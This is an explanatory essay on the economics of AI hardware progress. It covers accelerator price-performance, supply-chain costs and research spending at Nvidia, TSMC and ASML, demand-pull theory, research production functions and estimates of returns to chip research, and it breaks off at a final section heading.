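# How Market Demand and Research Spending Drive AI Hardware Progress

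## What hardware progress is and who pays for it

AI hardware is the equipment companies use to train AI models and run them for users. Its most important part is the accelerator, a chip that does many multiplications and additions at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw video-game images. The American company Nvidia sells the most. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

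Accelerators have improved quickly for two decades. Firms pay for most of the research behind this improvement because they expect to sell the results, so the pace of progress should depend, at least partly, on how much customers want to buy. It is hard to say how strong that dependence is, in part because "hardware progress" can mean several things and because the firm that sells the accelerators is usually not the firm that makes the transistors smaller.

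### Measuring progress

Price-performance is the number of computing operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. Some invented figures show how it differs from other common measures:

| | Old chip | New chip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (trillion operations per second) | 100 | 400 | 4× |
| Price | $10,000 | $20,000 | 2× |
| Power draw (watts) | 400 | 640 | 1.6× |
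| Transistors (billion) | 40 | 120 | 3× |
| Silicon area (mm²) | 800 | 1,600 | 2× |
| **Price-performance** (billion operations per second per dollar) | 10 | 20 | 2× |
| **Energy efficiency** (billion operations per second per watt) | 250 | 625 | 2.5× |
| **Transistor density** (million per mm²) | 50 | 75 | 1.5× |

The new chip is four times as fast as the old one but costs twice as much, so a dollar buys twice as much computing. Suppose a company owns 1,000 of the old chips and wants five times as much computing power. It can add 1,000 new chips for $20 million or 4,000 more old ones for $40 million. Installed computing power grows fivefold either way, but only the first option relies on technical progress. Figures for installed computing power therefore combine the effects of better chips and more chips.

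Real chips show the same gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares Nvidia's recent GB300 with its P100 of 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times more performance. (Epoch multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that switching to less precise numbers does not by itself count as progress.) In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted a growth rate to each feature of Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the kind AI mostly used, grew 69% a year. The rate at which the chip can fetch data from memory grew 30%, launch price 23% and power draw 9%. Memory speed per dollar therefore rose by less than 6% a year,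 so buyers whose programs spend their time waiting for data benefited much less than the gains in arithmetic speed suggest.

Price-performance can also change without any improvement in the hardware. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so after inflation, the same chip gave about a quarter more computing per dollar in 2025. Epoch also prices Google's TPU chips near what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. The TPU therefore looks like better value partly because Google both designs it and is its main user.

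Moore's law is about transistor density. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the forecast to every two years. People often stretch the phrase to cover speed or cost. Speed rose with density because of a separate regularity, Dennard scaling, which the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974. As a transistor shrinks, its voltage and current can shrink in proportion, so a given area of silicon draws the same power however many transistors it holds. While that held, each shrink made chips faster without making them hotter. It stopped holding in the mid-2000s because engineers could not lower voltages much further without the transistors leaking current. Designers turned to chips with many processors working in parallel, such as GPUs.

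Shrinking transistors still helps, but the gains from it alone are now fairly modest. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC plans to start volume production of its A14 process in 2028, a full generation beyond its newest process, N2. According to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), A14 will give 10 to 15% more speed at the same power, or 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, and close to 20% more density. The rest of the improvement has to come from design, memory and packaging, and other firms do much of that work.

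### Following one accelerator through the supply chain

Nvidia's B200 is an AI accelerator from the Blackwell generation, introduced in 2024. The typical buyer is a cloud company, which rents out time on the computers in its data centres. It pays a reported $30,000 to $40,000 per chip. Epoch AI estimates in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* that each chip costs about $6,400 to make. High-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, accounts for $2,900 of this. The packaging that joins memory and processor costs $1,100, and packages that fail their tests add about $1,000. The two pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic cost only $900.

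**The designer.** Nvidia keeps the difference between the chip's price and its production cost, a gross margin of around 80%. The margin is probably lower on the complete servers that bring in most of its revenue. Epoch AI's $6,400 production cost excludes research, so Nvidia pays for research out of its margin. That research covers the chip's layout and the software programmers need to use it. Google and Amazon do this design work in-house and recover the cost through their cloud businesses.

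Nvidia has no chip factories, so TSMC makes and packages its chips. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers and sold no chips under its own name. Its research goes into the manufacturing process. TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* put research spending for 2025 at NT$246 billion (roughly US$8 billion), or 6.5% of revenue. Revenue grew 32% that year and research spending grew 21%, so more sales brought more research, but not in proportion.

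Little of what a buyer pays for a B200 funds research into manufacturing. As a rough estimate, if TSMC receives about $2,000 for the chip's silicon and packaging and spends 6.5% of that on research, a $35,000 sale pays for about $130 of manufacturing research.

A few companies, including SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory and do their own research on memory cells and stacking. They have gained the most from spending on AI chip components. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of that spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

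Foundries and memory makers both buy machines from ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography systems use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, an advanced machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, costs €170 to €200 million, and the newest type costs about €350 million. ASML's *Strategic report* shows that the company spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, or 14% of its €32.7 billion in sales. That share is more than twice TSMC's. ASML in turn relies on 5,100 suppliers.

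ASML earns most of its money when chipmakers equip or expand factories, so its income depends on what they think they will sell some years later. A boom can take a while to reach ASML. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, wrote in the ASML report that the company at first expected AI to raise demand from only a limited share of its customers. It did not see AI driving expansion across most of them until the end of 2025.

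Demand forecasts pass up the supply chain along with money, and they can be unreliable. TSMC plans its factories by asking its customers, and the cloud companies that buy from them, how many chips they will want. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he believes each customer is honest, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several customers can each plan in good faith to win the same business, so TSMC discounts the total. It also checks the progress of data-centre construction to make sure that its chips will not end up in storage.

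### How demand could speed progress up

Demand drives progress first by giving firms more incentive to do research. Research is largely a fixed cost, so the cost per chip falls as a firm sells more chips. A design that costs $1 billion to develop adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip if the firm sells 100,000 of them, but only $200 if it sells five million, which is about the number of Blackwell chips that Epoch AI assumed in its cost estimate. A larger market can therefore make projects worthwhile that would otherwise lose money, which economists call the market-size effect.

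Sales also bring in cash. A firm with large profits can pay for research without persuading a bank or shareholder who cannot judge the project. Cash and the incentive to do research rise together in a boom, so their effects are hard to tell apart. If a lack of cash limits research, spending should rise after a good year even when the firm expects its market to shrink. If incentive matters more, spending should follow the firm's forecasts of its market.

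Hardware also improves through learning from production, which needs no separate research budget. As engineers make more units, they find out why some fail. The usual summary is a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. Packaging is a current example, because a failed package destroys the memory and silicon inside it, together worth about $3,800 in a B200. Failures add about $1,600 to the cost of each good chip if 70% of packages work, and about $400 if 90% do. Epoch AI reports that Blackwell's packaging yields were low early in production and have since improved. More output was probably not the only cause, since TSMC's engineers were also working on the problem directly.

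Finally, a new use can become large enough to justify its own circuits. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic to its GPUs in 2016, and in 2017 it added tensor cores, which multiply small grids of numbers in one step. Del Sozzo and colleagues credit the two changes with raising 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. A single generation of smaller transistors gives far less. But specialised circuits take up chip area that could serve other uses. Speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, has fallen on Nvidia's top chips since 2022. It is also unclear how often designers can repeat such a gain once they have shaped the chip around AI.

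### How demand could slow it down

Demand for AI chips can grow faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor silicon. They could in principle get more silicon by outbidding makers of phones and laptops, but they already used nearly all the packaging and memory, so output could grow only as fast as suppliers added equipment. Wei said in TSMC's July 2026 call that tight packaging supply was limiting his customers' growth. In a shortage like this, buyers wait longer for the better chip and keep using the older one. The shortage also hurts other markets that help pay for chip research. In the same call, TSMC said that consumer electronics was suffering from higher component prices.

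Shortages let sellers raise their margins, which directly cuts price-performance. If Nvidia took the 68% gross margin that TSMC earns, the B200 would sell for about $20,000 instead of $35,000, and its price-performance would rise by three quarters. Some margins are higher still. On the July call, Wei mentioned a memory company with a margin of 86%. But these profits can also pay for research on later chips, so a boom might depress price-performance at first and raise it afterwards.

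Demand might also pull engineers and money out of development and into output. TSMC starts up each new process in Taiwan because production has to work closely with its research staff, which suggests that production and research compete for some of the same people. TSMC is also putting more money into making more chips with an existing process. It used to stop adding capacity to a process once it reached its target, but in April 2026 it announced three more factories for its 3-nanometre process, which has been in volume production since 2022. In October, Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported plans for another. Still, there is little sign so far that this spending has delayed the next generation. In July, TSMC described A14 as on track, with customers submitting designs ahead of schedule.

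### How long each response takes

The quickest response to higher demand is to make more of an existing chip in existing factories. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the silicon about 16 weeks before shipment and package it about 8 weeks before, so they can fill extra orders in about four months if there is spare capacity.

Designing a new chip takes longer, and outsiders can't easily tell how long because firms seldom announce when they begin. Nvidia has released a new data-centre generation every one to two years since 2016, but several teams can work at once, so the gap between products understates how long each takes to design. The A14 process gives a better clue, because customers were already handing over finished chip layouts in mid-2026 for volume production in 2028. On a brand-new process, then, volume production starts about two years after the main design work is done.

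Wei said on TSMC's April 2026 call that a factory takes two to three years to build, then one to two more to reach full output. Strong demand can shorten this a little. American customers pressed TSMC to speed up its second Arizona factory, and The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reported that the company had moved the start of mass production from 2028 to the second half of 2027.

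A new manufacturing process takes even longer. According to TSMC, it now takes five to seven years to develop one, build the capacity and raise output. Equipment can take longer still. ASML needed almost ten years to deliver its newest lithography machine to full specification.

These delays matter for any claim about what the AI boom has done for hardware. The boom began with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Five to seven years before 2028 is 2021 to 2023, so TSMC must have started on A14 at about that time, before AI orders grew large or just as they began to. The accelerators on sale in 2026 use older processes, and sales of other kinds of chips paid for most of the development of those processes.

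## What economic theory predicts

Economists have long disagreed about how much the pace of invention depends on customers. On the demand-pull view, inventors work on whatever they expect to sell, so a growing market brings more inventions. On the technology-push view, the pace depends mainly on what science and engineering have made possible.

### Demand-pull and technology-push

Jacob Schmookler, an American economist who studied patents, made the best-known case for demand-pull. He stated his thesis in a chapter title of his 1966 book *Invention and Economic Growth*: *The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market*. Schmookler agreed that every invention builds on earlier knowledge, but in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962) he argued that this doesn't explain which possible inventions people actually make, or how long after they become possible.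 He thought expected costs and benefits explained most of both.

*Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) sets out the two premises of the demand-pull argument, that many people can invent and that they will switch to whatever pays. A larger market then attracts more inventors, partly because an invention earns more there and partly because more people run into the problem in their work.

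Schmookler's fullest early example was the American railroad. He used share prices as a measure of expected profit and compared them with railroad investment and patents over about a century. The three rose and fell together. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Patents generally changed direction one to three years after investment did. Since the patent office took a year or two to grant a patent, Schmookler inferred that people were inventing and investing at about the same time, which made it unlikely that waves of invention had caused the waves of investment. He also found that scientific discoveries had not obviously triggered the important inventions, though he said chemistry had played a "permissive role" in oil refining and paper making.

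This is better evidence about what people invent than about how much they invent. Railroad patents declined after 1912 because cars and trucks were taking the railroads' business, and inventors moved to more profitable fields. The total number of inventions could have stayed the same. The example also shows that technology affects demand, since the car shrank the market for railroad inventions.

In *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (1979), David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg reviewed the studies cited as support for demand-pull and thought many of them invalid. They objected mainly to how the studies used the word "demand". Economists normally use it to mean the quantity that buyers will take at each price, but most of the studies counted a much wider range of influences. If every unmet want counts as demand, demand-pull is almost impossible to disprove and explains little. People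 wanted cures for infectious diseases for centuries before doctors had many to offer. Mowery and Rosenberg thought demand was necessary for innovation but not sufficient.

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) reports that processors improved by 52% a year on a standard speed test from 1985 to 2005, and by 22% a year afterwards. The end of Dennard scaling can explain this slowdown, but a lack of customers can't, because sales of personal computers grew by an average of 9% a year between 2000 and 2010.

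Later work mostly treats the two views as complementary. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, argue that innovation requires close coordination between technical knowledge and market judgment. Di Stefano, Gambardella and Verona (2012), in *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies*, add that a firm needs its own skills to match the two.

### Market size and the cost of a design

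Suppose a new chip costs $500 million to design and saves each buyer $2,000 compared with the next-best chip. If the designer can charge for the whole saving, on top of production costs, it breaks even at 250,000 chips. In a market of 100,000 chips, the design is worth attempting only if it saves buyers at least $5,000 each. In a market of a million, $500 is enough, so engineers can take up ideas they had rejected when the market was smaller.

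The extra ideas that a larger market makes worth pursuing save less per chip than the ones the firm was already pursuing, so a market ten times as large probably won't make chips improve ten times as fast. Risk also raises the number of chips a designer must sell to break even. If half of all designs fail and a failed design costs as much as a successful one, the designer needs to sell 500,000 units of each successful design.

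Market size also affects how often a firm can afford to replace its products. A firm that sells 125,000 chips a year needs two years to recover the $500 million design cost, while a firm that sells 250,000 a year can bring out a new design every year.

*Directed Technical Change* (2002), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, models how market size affects which technologies firms improve. Firms can improve either of two technologies, each of which works with a different input, such as skilled or unskilled labour. Goods made with the scarcer input are more expensive, which gives firms a reason to improve its technology (the price effect). But an improvement to the technology for the more abundant input has more users (the market-size effect). Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. For given technologies,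 the relative profit from improving them is proportional to the relative supply of the two inputs raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. If σ is 2, doubling the supply of one input raises the relative profit from improving its technology by 41%. If σ is 0.5, the same doubling halves that relative profit.

The same reasoning suggests that an AI boom should affect components differently. GPUs and general-purpose processors can do some of the same jobs, so more GPU users should shift research from general-purpose processors to GPUs. But accelerators such as GPUs need memory. If processors become plentiful, memory becomes the scarce and expensive part, and research on it becomes more profitable.

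Acemoglu and Linn found in *Market Size in Innovation* that a 1% increase in the potential market for a type of drug led to 4 to 6% more new drugs of that type. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) argues that firms are better placed than governments to experiment, but that markets can still push technology in the wrong direction.

### Why some users get their own chips

For decades, most buyers used the same kind of processor. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip, and Intel designed a programmable one that could also do other jobs. Sales to many industries then paid for better general-purpose chips, which attracted more buyers. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described this cycle in 1992, and Thompson and Spanuth argue that it is now reversing.

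Their model is an extension of the break-even calculation. A buyer can spend the same money on one specialised chip or on a series of general-purpose chips, each better than the last. The specialised chip starts out faster but doesn't improve. It is worth buying if its initial speed advantage is at least

(e^(gT) − 1) / (gT)

where T is the number of years for which the same money would keep the buyer in general-purpose chips, and g is the natural logarithm of one plus their yearly improvement. The expression is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over those years, relative to their speed at the start. T depends on N, the number of specialised chips made, because a larger N spreads the design cost more thinly. With a design cost of $30 million, a production cost of $50 per chip and a new general-purpose chip every four years, T = 2 × (1 + 600,000/N).

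Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many specialised chips a market must need before switching to them pays off. They used two rates of improvement in performance per dollar from US government statistics: 48% a year for 2000–2004 and 8% a year for 2008–2013.

| Speed advantage of specialised chip | Break-even volume if general-purpose chips improve 48% a year | Break-even volume if they improve 8% a year |
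|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

When general-purpose chips improved quickly, they soon caught up with a specialized chip that was only twice as fast, so only a very large market could justify switching to specialized chips. After that improvement slowed, much smaller markets could justify the switch.

The direction of this result is more believable than the numbers in the right-hand column. For a 10× advantage and 27,000 chips, T is about 46 years, and nobody runs a chip that long. The 8% figure is also doubtful. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that the official price index missed much of the improvement because Intel had stopped cutting the prices of older chips when it released better ones.

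Break-even volumes may be lower still for AI accelerators. In the model, break-even volume is proportional to design cost divided by production cost per chip. That ratio is 600,000 in Thompson and Spanuth's example. For a $500 million design that costs $6,400 per chip to make, like Nvidia's B200, it is about 78,000, so every number in the table would be almost eight times smaller. The model also assumes that both kinds of chip carry the same markup, but a cloud company that designs its own accelerator avoids paying Nvidia's markup, which gives it another reason to design one.

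Google's TPU fits the theory well. In 2013 Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as many data centres. It developed its first TPU in 15 months, at a cost that outside experts estimated at tens of millions of dollars. Google was its own customer, so it could be confident about how many chips it would need, and neural networks gain a lot from specialised circuits.

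Other users lack either the demand or the kind of workload that would justify specialised chips. Banks and shops would buy plenty of database chips, but transactions arrive unpredictably and often have to be processed in order, so special circuits help little. Climate modellers could benefit from specialised chips, but there are too few of them to pay for a design. Old software is another obstacle. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of rewriting it at $11 a line, or about $500 million for a program the size of Microsoft Office. These users stay on general-purpose chips, and each large customer that switches to specialised chips reduces the money available to improve general-purpose ones.

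Thompson and Spanuth expected this to slow the whole industry down. The cost of a leading-edge factory had been rising 11% a year, while total chip sales had been growing only 5% a year. The number of companies with such factories had fallen from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by the mid-2010s. They argued that manufacturers would have to slow down dramatically within about ten years, and many of the experts they interviewed doubted that shrinking transistors past the 7-nanometre process would be worth the cost. TSMC has since gone well past 7 nanometres, although it now introduces a new process about every three years instead of every two.

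The difference probably exists partly because specialised chips split up design budgets much more than manufacturing budgets. TSMC sells the same processes to hundreds of customers, including designers of phone chips, AI accelerators and general-purpose processors, so it can still receive the money when a user switches from one kind of chip to another. Chips for the largest specialised markets now use advanced processes, whereas Thompson and Spanuth expected specialised chips to use mostly older, cheaper ones.

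### The research production function

Demand and technical opportunity both have a place in an equation that growth economists use, the research production function. For chips, it is

growth rate of H = c × R^λ × H^(−β)

Here H is hardware quality, such as price-performance, and R is research input. Demand affects H through R, because firms do more research when they expect more sales. The constant c is how easy progress is to begin with. The exponent λ is usually between 0 and 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The diminishing-returns parameter β measures how fast improvement gets harder. If β is 0.5, each doubling of quality cuts the growth from a given amount of research by about 30%.

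If β were zero, doubling research would raise the growth rate permanently. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model has this property. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers in rich countries had multiplied, but economic growth had not accelerated in this way. Estimates for chips also put β above zero.

With β above zero, steady progress needs growing research. For H to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant. R^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of research, and H^(−β) falls at β times the growth rate of quality. The two cancel out when

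growth rate of H = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Only the growth rate of research matters here, not the amount. If research stays constant, chips keep improving, but more and more slowly. After t years, quality grows by at most 1/(βt) a year. If β is 0.5, that limit is 10% a year after 20 years and 5% after 40.

A one-off increase in research still improves quality. In an invented example with continuous compounding, λ is 1, β is 0.5 and research grows 10% a year, so quality grows 20% a year. Research then doubles overnight and continues to grow at 10% a year from its new level.

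| Years after the doubling | Yearly growth of quality | Quality compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.0× |
| 5 | 29% | 1.9× |
| 10 | 25% | 2.7× |
| 20 | 21% | 3.5× |
| Long run | 20% | 4.0× |

After a one-off doubling of research, growth in chip quality doubles at first, but better chips are harder to improve, so growth gradually returns to 20%. Quality ends up four times as high as it would have been, which is equivalent to having each generation of chips about seven years early. Research growing at 10% a year would also have taken about seven years to double. For any values of λ and β, a one-off increase in research brings progress forward in the long run by as long as research would have taken to reach the new level on its own.

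However, a temporary increase in research gives chips a lead that shrinks over time. If research returns to its old path after five years, chips are 1.9 times as good at that point as they would otherwise have been, but only about 1.2 times as good after 20 years.

When λ is 1, the equation also implies that H^β rises in proportion to cumulative research. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research therefore produces 1/β doublings of quality. The research returns, r, are equal to 1/β, which is 2 in the example.

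If firms spend a fixed share of their sales on research, market growth determines how fast chip quality improves in the long run. Better chips can also enlarge the market. Suppose sales grow 6% a year for reasons unrelated to quality, and each 1% improvement in quality adds 0.2% to sales. Quality then grows 20% a year, compared with 12% without this feedback. If each 1% improvement added 0.5% to sales, the feedback would fully offset the diminishing returns to research, and growth would keep accelerating. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar threshold for an economy in which AI also does research. If customers instead respond to cheaper computing by spending less on it in total, better chips shrink the research budget.

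The equation includes no delay between research and results, although new chip manufacturing processes take years to develop. R also measures research effort rather than spending. If every chip company hires at once, some of the extra spending goes to higher pay for engineers instead of more research.

### Competition

How much research a market pays for also depends on how many firms compete in it. Economists have good arguments both that more competition increases research and that it reduces it.

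Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has a weak incentive to innovate, because a new product replaces its existing sales. Economists call this the replacement effect. If a chip company with no rivals earns $10 billion a year in profit, and a better chip would raise this to $12 billion, the better chip is worth only $2 billion a year to the company. A newcomer has no existing profit to lose, so everything it earned from the chip would be a gain.

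The monopolist's incentive changes if a rival might develop the chip first. Suppose the rival would then earn $6 billion a year and the old monopolist only $3 billion, because competition pushes prices down. Developing the chip first is now worth $9 billion a year to the monopolist, compared with $6 billion to the rival. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. It implies that the threat of competition matters more than the number of firms already in the market.

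Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with market power drive much of technical progress. They have profits to pay for research and can expect to profit from the results, which a firm in a crowded market can't count on. Scherer (1965) used patent data and found that any such benefit of market power was "very modest", although larger sales gave firms more incentive and resources to invent.

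In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four co-authors combined the two sides in one model, which predicts that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, following an inverted U. When two firms have equally good products, tougher competition cuts their current profits by more than it cuts the profits of a firm that gets ahead, so both try harder to get ahead. When one firm already leads, tougher competition makes catching up less rewarding, so the firm behind does less research. The first effect is stronger when competition is weak, because most industries then have evenly matched firms. When competition is fierce, most industries have a leader and a follower, so the second effect is stronger.

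The chip industry's place on this curve is unclear. Nvidia and TSMC both lead their markets by a wide margin, which in the model would make more competition harmful. But the model assumes that a leader stops innovating until its rival catches up, and neither company has done that. Nvidia's largest customers also design their own accelerators, so Nvidia is more like Gilbert and Newbery's threatened monopolist than Arrow's secure one.

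### Gains that firms cannot capture

Firms do research for their own profit, but others usually get much of the benefit, partly because of pricing. Suppose the $500 million chip would save one group of buyers $4,000 each on 100,000 chips, and another group $1,000 each on 200,000. The total saving is $600 million, so the chip is worth designing. But if the designer has to charge everyone the same price, it can earn at most $400 million above production costs, by selling only to the first group, so it won't design the chip.

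Competitors also learn from one another's work. They can take a new chip apart, read the patents or hire the engineers. Chipmakers that buy from the same equipment supplier also all get its improvements. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. Because firms keep so little of the value, theory predicts that they do less research than would be best for everyone.

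Some research is worth more to the firm that funds it than to society. A slightly better chip can take a large market from a rival, so the winner's profit is mostly the rival's loss and buyers gain little. Two firms may also pay separately for the same discovery. Most economists think the benefits that firms fail to capture outweigh such cases, but a large research budget is still not always a sign of fast progress.

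Benefits that nobody foresees are the hardest to capture. Even technically sophisticated companies told Thompson and Spanuth that they couldn't predict how much they would gain from redesigning a chip. Users more often try existing hardware to see whether it helps. This is how GPUs came to be used for deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Nvidia had no reason to expect sales to AI companies when it was designing graphics chips around 2000, so those sales can't have motivated the research.

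## What the long-run records show

Estimating research returns takes two long records, one of how much research chip firms did and one of how much their chips improved. The best-known pair, which runs from 1971 to 2014, is from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 has the same main result, that doubling the density of chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

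### Counting the researchers

The four economists added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. They included early leaders that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so counting only today's large firms would have greatly understated early research and overstated its growth. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they estimated the share of research devoted to semiconductors from the share of patents that concerned them.

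They then divided each year's spending by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. If spending rises tenfold while pay doubles, this number rises only fivefold. The method also gives less weight to less able researchers, if firms pay them less. It doesn't correct for a hiring rush in which chip engineers' pay rises faster than other graduates' pay.

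By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The paper measures chip improvement by the number of transistors on a leading processor, which doubled about every two years. That is 35% a year with continuous compounding, or 41% from one year to the next. The paper treats this growth as constant. If it had slowed by the end of the period, each researcher would have achieved even less than the paper estimates.

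### From growth rates to research returns

Transistor counts doubled every two years, which makes 21.5 doublings in 43 years, or about a three-million-fold rise. Research rose 18-fold, which is 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of research went with about five doublings of density, so r is about 5. Dividing the yearly growth rate of density (35%) by that of research (6.8%) also gives about 5.1. The diminishing-returns parameter, β, is the inverse of r, about 0.2.

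r is defined in terms of cumulative research, but these figures are yearly. This doesn't matter if research had already been growing at the same rate for a long time, because the cumulative total then grows as fast as the yearly amount. But the chip industry was young in 1971. If all earlier chip research amounted to only five years' work at the 1971 level, cumulative research would have grown about 50-fold by 2014, and r would be closer to 4.

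The ratio of growth rates also gives only λ/β, the ratio of the two exponents in the research production function, and not β alone. Bloom and colleagues redid their figures with λ at 0.75, which means that doubling the number of researchers in a given year raises that year's progress by only 68%. β for chips then falls to about 0.15, but r stays at about 5, so extra research eventually improves chips by the same amount, but more slowly.

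Bloom and colleagues made similar estimates for other fields. In the table, research productivity is yearly growth per effective researcher, and the last column is calculated from β.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Long-run gain from doubling research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% | 0.2 | 32× |
| Sales of American listed firms | 11.1% | 1.1 | 1.9× |
| Productivity of the American economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 1.2× |
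| Wheat yields | 3.3–6.1% | 3.7–6.8 | 1.1–1.2× |
| Corn yields | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 1.1–1.2× |

Chips have the mildest diminishing returns of any field in the study, apart from one of the two estimates for cotton. That estimate has an oddly negative β, which would mean that cotton yields became easier to improve.

Ideas for better chips are getting harder to find, because it took 18 researchers in 2014 to produce the growth that one produced in 1971. Yet each doubling of research effort produced far more improvement in chips than elsewhere. These findings are compatible. Each doubling of chip density makes the next only slightly harder, but research productivity still fell fast because density doubled more than 21 times.

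If firms had kept research at its 1971 level and r is 5, transistor counts would still have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014, to roughly their actual 1991 level. But annual growth would have slowed from 35% to 9%.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms kept paying for more research because demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify it, despite falling research productivity. They call this explanation plausible but don't test it. It explains how progress could continue. *Draft for comment*, an essay about their study, makes the related point that ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself imply stagnation.

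However, the comparison between fields depends on the units. A transistor half as wide takes up a quarter of the area, so halving the width counts as two doublings of density. If Bloom and colleagues had measured progress by width, r for chips would be about 2.5. That is still far above the figure for wheat, but no natural unit makes a doubling of transistors equal to a doubling of wheat.

### How far the criticisms move the estimate

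José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, objected that the study pools very different firms. Intel has by far the largest research budget in the data, followed by the equipment makers as a group. The data also pool TSMC with chip designers such as Broadcom, and designing a network chip doesn't help shrink transistors.

Ricón also wondered whether Intel had become wasteful, rather than ideas having become scarce. Intel's research budget grew 6.7-fold from 1996 to 2015, while its rival AMD's grew 2.4-fold. Yet between 2016 and 2020, AMD's processors became six times as fast on one test, while Intel's became 1.5 times as fast. This comparison makes AMD look more efficient than it was, because AMD started from behind and some of the research for its chips is in the budget of TSMC, which makes them.

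The table shows how r changes with the choice of firms, if density doubles every two years.

| Whose research counts | Period | Rise in effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms, main estimate | 1971–2014 | 18× | 5.2 |
| All firms, weighted by share of patents in semiconductors | 1971–2014 | 8× | 7.2 |
| Broader count, with conglomerates and memory specialists at half weight | 1971–2014 | 26× | 4.6 |
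| Intel only | 1971–2014 | 347× | 2.5 |
| TSMC and equipment makers (Nintil) | 1995–2015 | 8× | 3.3 |

The last row is Ricón's own recalculation, which leaves out firms that design chips. Effort rose eightfold, as in the lowest of the original estimates, but over 20 years instead of 43. That is about 10% a year, faster than in the main estimate. This faster growth lowers r to 3.3. Ricón concluded from the matching eightfold rise that the original result stands, and research productivity does fall in both cases.

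This figure is probably too low. TSMC was only eight years old in 1995 and had a small research budget, and the count leaves out Intel and IBM, which were also developing new manufacturing processes. The Intel-only figure has the same problem to a greater degree. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that narrow measures of research in a new field often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. They also call dividing one growth rate by another "naive" and recommend it only for rough estimates.

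Research outside the chip industry has the opposite effect. Bloom and colleagues point out that a discovery in a field like materials science makes chip researchers look more productive, so it can't explain why their productivity fell. But if outside research produced some of the 21.5 doublings, doubling the chip industry's own research would achieve less than an r of 5 implies.

A smaller problem with the measure of progress is that transistor counts rose partly because chips became larger. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, report that the area of a chip component shrank about 400,000-fold between 1969 and 2014. Density therefore doubled 18.6 times in 45 years, instead of 22.5, which lowers r from 5.2 to about 4.3.

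Leaving out the Intel-only count, these choices put r between about 3 and 7. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, also estimates r at about 5 for recent years. It lowers this to about 3 for human labour alone, assuming that labour makes up 60% of research inputs. It expects r to fall as firms use up the easier improvements.

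### Did chip prices stop falling?

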